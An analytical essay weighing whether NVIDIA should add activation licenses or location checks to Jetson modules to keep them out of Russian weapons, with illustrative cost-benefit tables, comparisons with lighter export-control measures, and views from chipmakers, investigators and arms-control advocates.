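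Some weapons look for civilian objects instead of military ones. Ukrainian officials say the Molniya that crashed in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was trained to recognize propane tanks. A gas company might use the same images to train an inspection drone to find leaks.

NVIDIA could also have the module run a second network that watches the camera feed for signs of a battlefield, such as trenches or burnt-out vehicles. It would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose that a million modules each ran for eight hours a day, with one check a minute, and that the network gave a false alarm once in every million checks. The modules would make

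1,000,000 × 480 = 480 million checks a day,

and 480 of them would wrongly stop an honest customer's machine. Those errors would fall most often on people who work around wreckage, including mine-clearing teams, rescue workers and journalists.

A weapons maker could buy one module and test its program against the network in private, changing the images or the order of the calculations until the module no longer rejected it. It could then copy the working version onto all its drones.

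## Would device-level controls be worth their cost?

NVIDIA could build an activation license or a location check into future Jetsons, though both have weaknesses. Either would be worthwhile if it kept enough modules out of weapons to justify the trouble it caused other buyers. Nobody has published the figures needed to judge this, but a rough estimate shows which figures matter most.

### How many weapons would go without a module?

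Take all the weapons that would otherwise carry a Jetson. A control denies one of them its module only if the maker would have used a newly made module, that module has the control, the control holds, and the maker has no adequate substitute. The share of weapons denied a module is therefore

newly made × has the control × control holds × no substitute.

With purely illustrative values of 60%, 80%, 50% and 30%, this gives

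0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.072,

or about 7%. The table changes one value at a time and leaves the other three alone.

| Factor | Starting value | Low value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly made module | 0.6 | 0.2 gives 2.4% | 0.9 gives 10.8% |
| Module has the control | 0.8 | 0.4 gives 3.6% | 1.0 gives 9.0% |
| Control holds | 0.5 | 0.1 gives 1.4% | 0.9 gives 13.0% |
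| No substitute | 0.3 | 0.05 gives 1.2% | 0.8 gives 19.2% |

Doubling any of the four factors doubles the result, but the last one has the widest plausible range. It also limits what better engineering can achieve. Even if every new module had a control that nobody could defeat, the result would be only 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%.

The starting values are probably generous. A front company can usually obtain a license, so a control might hold in 20% of cases instead of 50%. Many makers of FPV drones already use an Orange Pi or something cheaper, so perhaps 5% of them have no substitute. These changes reduce the result to about 0.5%. For a weapon like the V2U, which might have no substitute for its Jetson in 60% of cases, the result would be about 6%.

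Multiplying the four values also assumes they are unrelated, which is unlikely. A maker with no substitute has the most to gain from breaking the lock, and a cruise missile program can pay engineers to try. If the control held against only a quarter of the makers with no substitute, the original 7% would drop to 3.6%.

The result would also change over time. In the first year, most modules in circulation would be old ones without the control. If 20% were new and half the makers were unable to switch, the result would be 4%. Some years later, 90% of the modules might be new, but if only 10% of makers still depended on them, the result would be 3.6%. The benefit would peak between those two points, and NVIDIA would keep paying for the control after the peak.

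A weapon can usually still fly without a module. Kateryna Bondar estimates that one FPV drone with automated guidance is as effective as about four without it. A drone that lost its module would therefore lose three-quarters of its effect, so removing the module from 7.2% of the drones would reduce the combined effect of all the drones by 5.4%.

### What honest buyers would pay

To estimate the cost of device-level controls, suppose that NVIDIA sells a million modules a year and that 10,000 of them would go into Russian weapons without the controls. Both numbers are invented, and the costs in the next table are guesses chosen to be moderate.

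| Cost | Assumption | Per module |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | $20 million, spread over five years of sales | $4.00 |
| Customer support | 2% of modules need help, at $25 each | $0.50 |
| Registration | Ten minutes of the buyer's time at $30 an hour | $5.00 |
| Modules stopped by mistake | One in 1,000, at $2,000 each | $2.00 |
| Total | | $11.50 |

This adds about 3% to the cost of a $399 kit, or $11.5 million a year across all buyers. At 7.2%, the control would deny modules to 720 weapons a year, for about $16,000 each. At the 0.5% estimated for FPV drones, the cost would be roughly $240,000 per weapon. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost a few thousand dollars apiece, so even $16,000 would buy several.

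Averages understate the burden on small buyers. A robot maker could register 5,000 modules in one upload, while a student would go through the whole process for a single board. Students and hobbyists also have no company papers to show an issuer. A teacher who orders thirty kits for a class might look more suspicious than a well-prepared front company.

Mistakes would also harm some users more than others. A shop can manage for a day without its checkout camera, but a hospital may have patients waiting for a scanner. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the machines that contain its GPUs. That list covers the company's GPUs in general, but NVIDIA also advertises edge modules for healthcare. Medical equipment makers would have to make sure an expired license could never interrupt treatment.

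The table leaves out rare disasters. A fault or break-in at the licensing service could stop many machines at once. If a million modules stood idle for a day, costing their owners $100 each, the damage would be $100 million. One such day every ten years would nearly double the annual cost. Offline licenses would reduce the danger, because modules with time left on their licenses would keep running while the issuer repaired the service. But the ability to cut off smuggled modules quickly would also let the issuer cut off legitimate ones quickly by mistake.

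Location tracking also raises privacy concerns. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds that data-center operators already record each GPU's power use and temperature, which can reveal more about a customer than the GPU's location does. It adds that location data would go to companies, which would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is a reasonable answer for data centers, whose addresses are seldom secret, but a student probably keeps a module at home, so its location could reveal where the student lives.

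Data-center customers also benefit from being monitored. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software warns operators about failing hardware, and customers can inspect its published source code, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. The owner of one Jetson has no fleet to manage and would gain very little from a similar program.

### Trust and lost sales

Buyers may distrust a control even before it exists. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over concerns that its H20 data-center chip could be tracked and turned off remotely. About two weeks earlier, the US government had let the company resume H20 sales to China, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's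 tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature (TRT World, 2025). NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control.

The regulator published no technical evidence. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains, so NVIDIA could receive one without having done anything wrong. But the regulator did point to a real proposal, which Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* identifies as the Chip Security Act. Members of Congress had introduced the bill less than three months earlier. It was far from becoming law, and it would not have required NVIDIA to include a kill switch.

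China had other reasons to discourage purchases. It wants its own chipmakers to grow, and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the point of allowing the sales was to keep China "addicted" to American technology. The episode shows that a proposed control can give a rival government an argument against American chips, but not how many sales NVIDIA lost because of that argument.

In its blog post on backdoors, NVIDIA calls a kill switch a gift to hackers and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. As a precedent, it cites the Clipper Chip, in which researchers found serious flaws. NVIDIA accepts optional software that the user controls, but argues that a hardwired switch would be a permanent flaw.

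Part of this argument is about secrecy, and that part would not apply to an activation license that NVIDIA disclosed on the box. The objection to a single point of failure would still apply, because the issuer's key could be used to unlock or disable every module. The car comparison also fits an activation license better than a location check, since the license is supposed to let someone other than the owner decide whether the machine runs.

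A factory in India or Brazil might reasonably ask whether Washington could one day order the issuer to refuse its renewals. If 5% of a million customers chose another brand over this, NVIDIA would lose about $20 million in sales at $399 each. Those orders would also help pay for competitors to improve their boards' software, making it easier for weapons makers to switch. If the share of weapons makers with no substitute fell from 30% to 20%, the share of weapons denied modules by the control would fall from 7.2% to 4.8%.

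### Ukraine and its allies use the same modules

The most common guidance units on Ukrainian FPV drones are cheap and do not need a Jetson, but some drones that Ukraine uses do. The American company Skydio, for example, builds a Jetson Orin into its X10 reconnaissance drone, which Ukrainian forces use. NVIDIA's terms of sale exclude military use even by friendly armies, so a license issuer who enforced them strictly would refuse a Ukrainian drone maker as well as a Russian one.

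A government issuer could approve Ukrainian buyers, but a list of those buyers would be dangerous. It would show which small workshops were building drones, how many modules each had bought and possibly where they were stored, which is information Russian intelligence would want.

Delays and errors would matter too. Suppose Ukraine and its suppliers put 20,000 Jetsons a year into drones, while the control keeps 720 out of Russian ones. If licensing problems disabled

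720 ÷ 20,000 = 3.6%

of the Ukrainian modules, both sides would lose the same number. The Starlink whitelist did far less harm to Ukraine than to Russia, but Russia had no equal replacement for Starlink ready.

After drones lost their Starshield connections in October 2026, Ukrainian designers may prefer processors that nobody abroad can switch off. Many of the obvious alternatives are Chinese, so a control meant to deprive Russia of American modules could make Ukraine more dependent on China.

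NVIDIA could avoid much of this by supplying an unlocked version to approved military customers, as makers of satellite receivers do. The locked version would then mainly inconvenience civilians. Russia could recover some unlocked modules from crashed drones or buy them from corrupt officials, but probably not enough to supply a factory.

### Lighter measures on the same scale

Governments and companies could instead improve the checks they already make on sales. To compare these improvements with a lock, the next table multiplies the share of diverted modules that each measure would reach by the share of those it would stop for good, and then by the same 30% of makers with no substitute. "For good" means that the buyer does not find the module somewhere else. These values are also illustrative.

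| Measure | Reach | Stopped for good | Weapons denied a module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation license, starting values | 0.48 | 0.5 | 7.2% |
| Activation license that front companies can often obtain | 0.48 | 0.15 | 2.2% |
| Serial-number records kept through resale | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| Identity checks on bulk orders | 0.7 | 0.15 | 3.2% |
| Duties on carrier-board makers | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.8% |
| Faster tracing of recovered parts | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.8% |
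| Sanctions on repeat intermediaries | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.0% |

By these guesses, no lighter measure is as effective as a lock that holds half the time, but several are about as effective as a lock that front companies can often get around. These measures also apply to modules already in shops and warehouses, which a lock would come too late to cover. The percentages cannot be added together, because two measures may catch the same module.

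An identity check could apply only to orders of, say, twenty or more modules, which would spare nearly all students and hobbyists. A smuggler who wanted 500 could easily split the purchase into 27 orders of nineteen or fewer, but would need more accounts, payments and delivery addresses, and a distributor that compares its orders might notice them. The check would not stop a genuine robotics firm from reselling its stock.

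Serial-number records would help there. Each reseller would record the numbers it sold and the buyer's name, as car dealers do, and keep the record for several years. The sellers would hold these records themselves, so there would be no central registry to steal. A trader who intends to break the law will not keep honest records, but investigators would at least be able to trace the earlier sales to that trader.

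The value of the records depends on whether people use them to trace modules, and Jackson notes that few have tried to do so publicly. Ukraine could publish or share every module serial number it can read, and NVIDIA could promise to name each module's first customer within, for example, two weeks. NVIDIA would need a few staff for this, and honest buyers would not be inconvenienced. The main difficulty is that even a fast trace may lead to a company that has recently closed.

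Makers of carrier boards and finished computers are promising targets for stricter requirements because they buy repeatedly from NVIDIA or its distributors. NVIDIA could require a company like Leetop to record its customers, not resell to Russia, and impose the same ban on its buyers. If Leetop's computers kept appearing in drones, NVIDIA could reduce its supply. A weapons maker could respond by designing its own carrier board, which takes some engineering but is routine work for an electronics company.

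Most of the suppliers that Yle found made only one shipment, so the case for sanctions on repeat intermediaries depends on whether a few large traders account for most of the value. Customs investigators could find out by ranking the suppliers by shipment value.

Fear of prosecution can also stop a sale. RBC-Ukraine reports that when one smuggling channel for NVIDIA's H100 and H200 processors broke down, Chinese intermediaries urgently tried to order from an independent US company, which refused because of the risk of criminal charges. The refusal required no change to the chips, although the case involved data-center processors and a seller may be less careful with cheap modules.

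Ukrainian military intelligence wants governments to go further. In War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, it asks them to list goods that need extra checks, ban their re-export to Russia, Belarus and North Korea, and inspect deliveries to risky countries more closely. It also asks them to punish negligence and involve banks, as they do against money laundering.

Bank checks could also make substitutes harder to buy, which the table doesn't account for. A Chinese bank that fears US sanctions may refuse a Russian drone factory's payment for Orange Pis as well as for Jetsons. If so, the 30% would rise. At 50%, a bank check that reached half the purchases and stopped a fifth of those would deny processors to 5% of weapons. The factory could still pay through smaller banks or intermediaries, and legitimate trade with Russia's neighbors would slow.

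### Four views of what to do

Advocates of hardware controls can argue that no other measure can track a product once somebody resells it. The Action Fund adds that without location checks, governments must choose between blocking sales to whole regions and tolerating smuggling. It cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. That is at least about $36,000 a chip, so a control costing $11.50 would add only about 0.03% to the price. This is a good argument for controls on data-center chips, but it is much weaker for a Jetson, which already sells to most countries without a license, and the control would open no new market for it.

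The case for controlling edge modules is stronger for future weapons, which may need to search, navigate and coordinate with one another using onboard processors. Only a few companies may make processors that can do all of this. If 80% of weapon makers then had no substitute, a control that worked half the time would deny modules to 19% of weapons. NVIDIA would need to start years earlier, because old modules stay on the market so long. It could put a secret key in every new module now, at little cost to buyers, and decide about licenses later. But Chinese chipmakers are improving, and may well offer a substitute before a control becomes useful.

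Chipmakers can reply that device-level controls would burden a million honest customers to inconvenience a few thousand smugglers, who could buy a Chinese board instead. They can argue this while accepting that smuggling happens. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told senators on December 3 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China. He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with the export rules. The company prefers to strengthen its own checks. According to Voltgrid News, it will appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to the chief executive and the board, and will continue inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

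The Action Fund quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to chip smuggling because it is profitable. Profit may explain some conduct in the data-center market, but it explains little about Jetsons, because ten thousand smuggled modules at $399 each would bring in about $4 million, a trivial sum for NVIDIA. The company has a stronger financial reason to avoid upsetting its other customers, and for that reason it might neglect even inexpensive measures, such as faster tracing, unless somebody pressed it to act.

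People who investigate sanctions evasion can point out that a lock on Jetsons would not affect the thousands of other components in the Ukrainian database. Closing a trading company or its bank account may interrupt the supply of motors, radios and flight controllers as well as modules. These investigators also already have evidence, including names, shipments and addresses. But governments have used such evidence for nearly five years, and recently made parts still reach Russian factories.

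Supporters of limits on autonomous weapons would regulate what a weapon does rather than the components it contains. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limiting the rest to military targets in places without civilians. A drone sent to pick out a propane tank at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia would break such a rule whether it carried a Jetson or an Orange Pi, so switching processors would not get around it. Farmers could still use the same modules freely.

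Russia is the obvious obstacle to a treaty on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance with a treaty whose limits depend on a drone's software. A treaty might still influence countries that care about their reputation, including some that buy or sell drones, and it would give prosecutors a clearer standard after a strike. But it would not keep modules out of Russian factories in the meantime.
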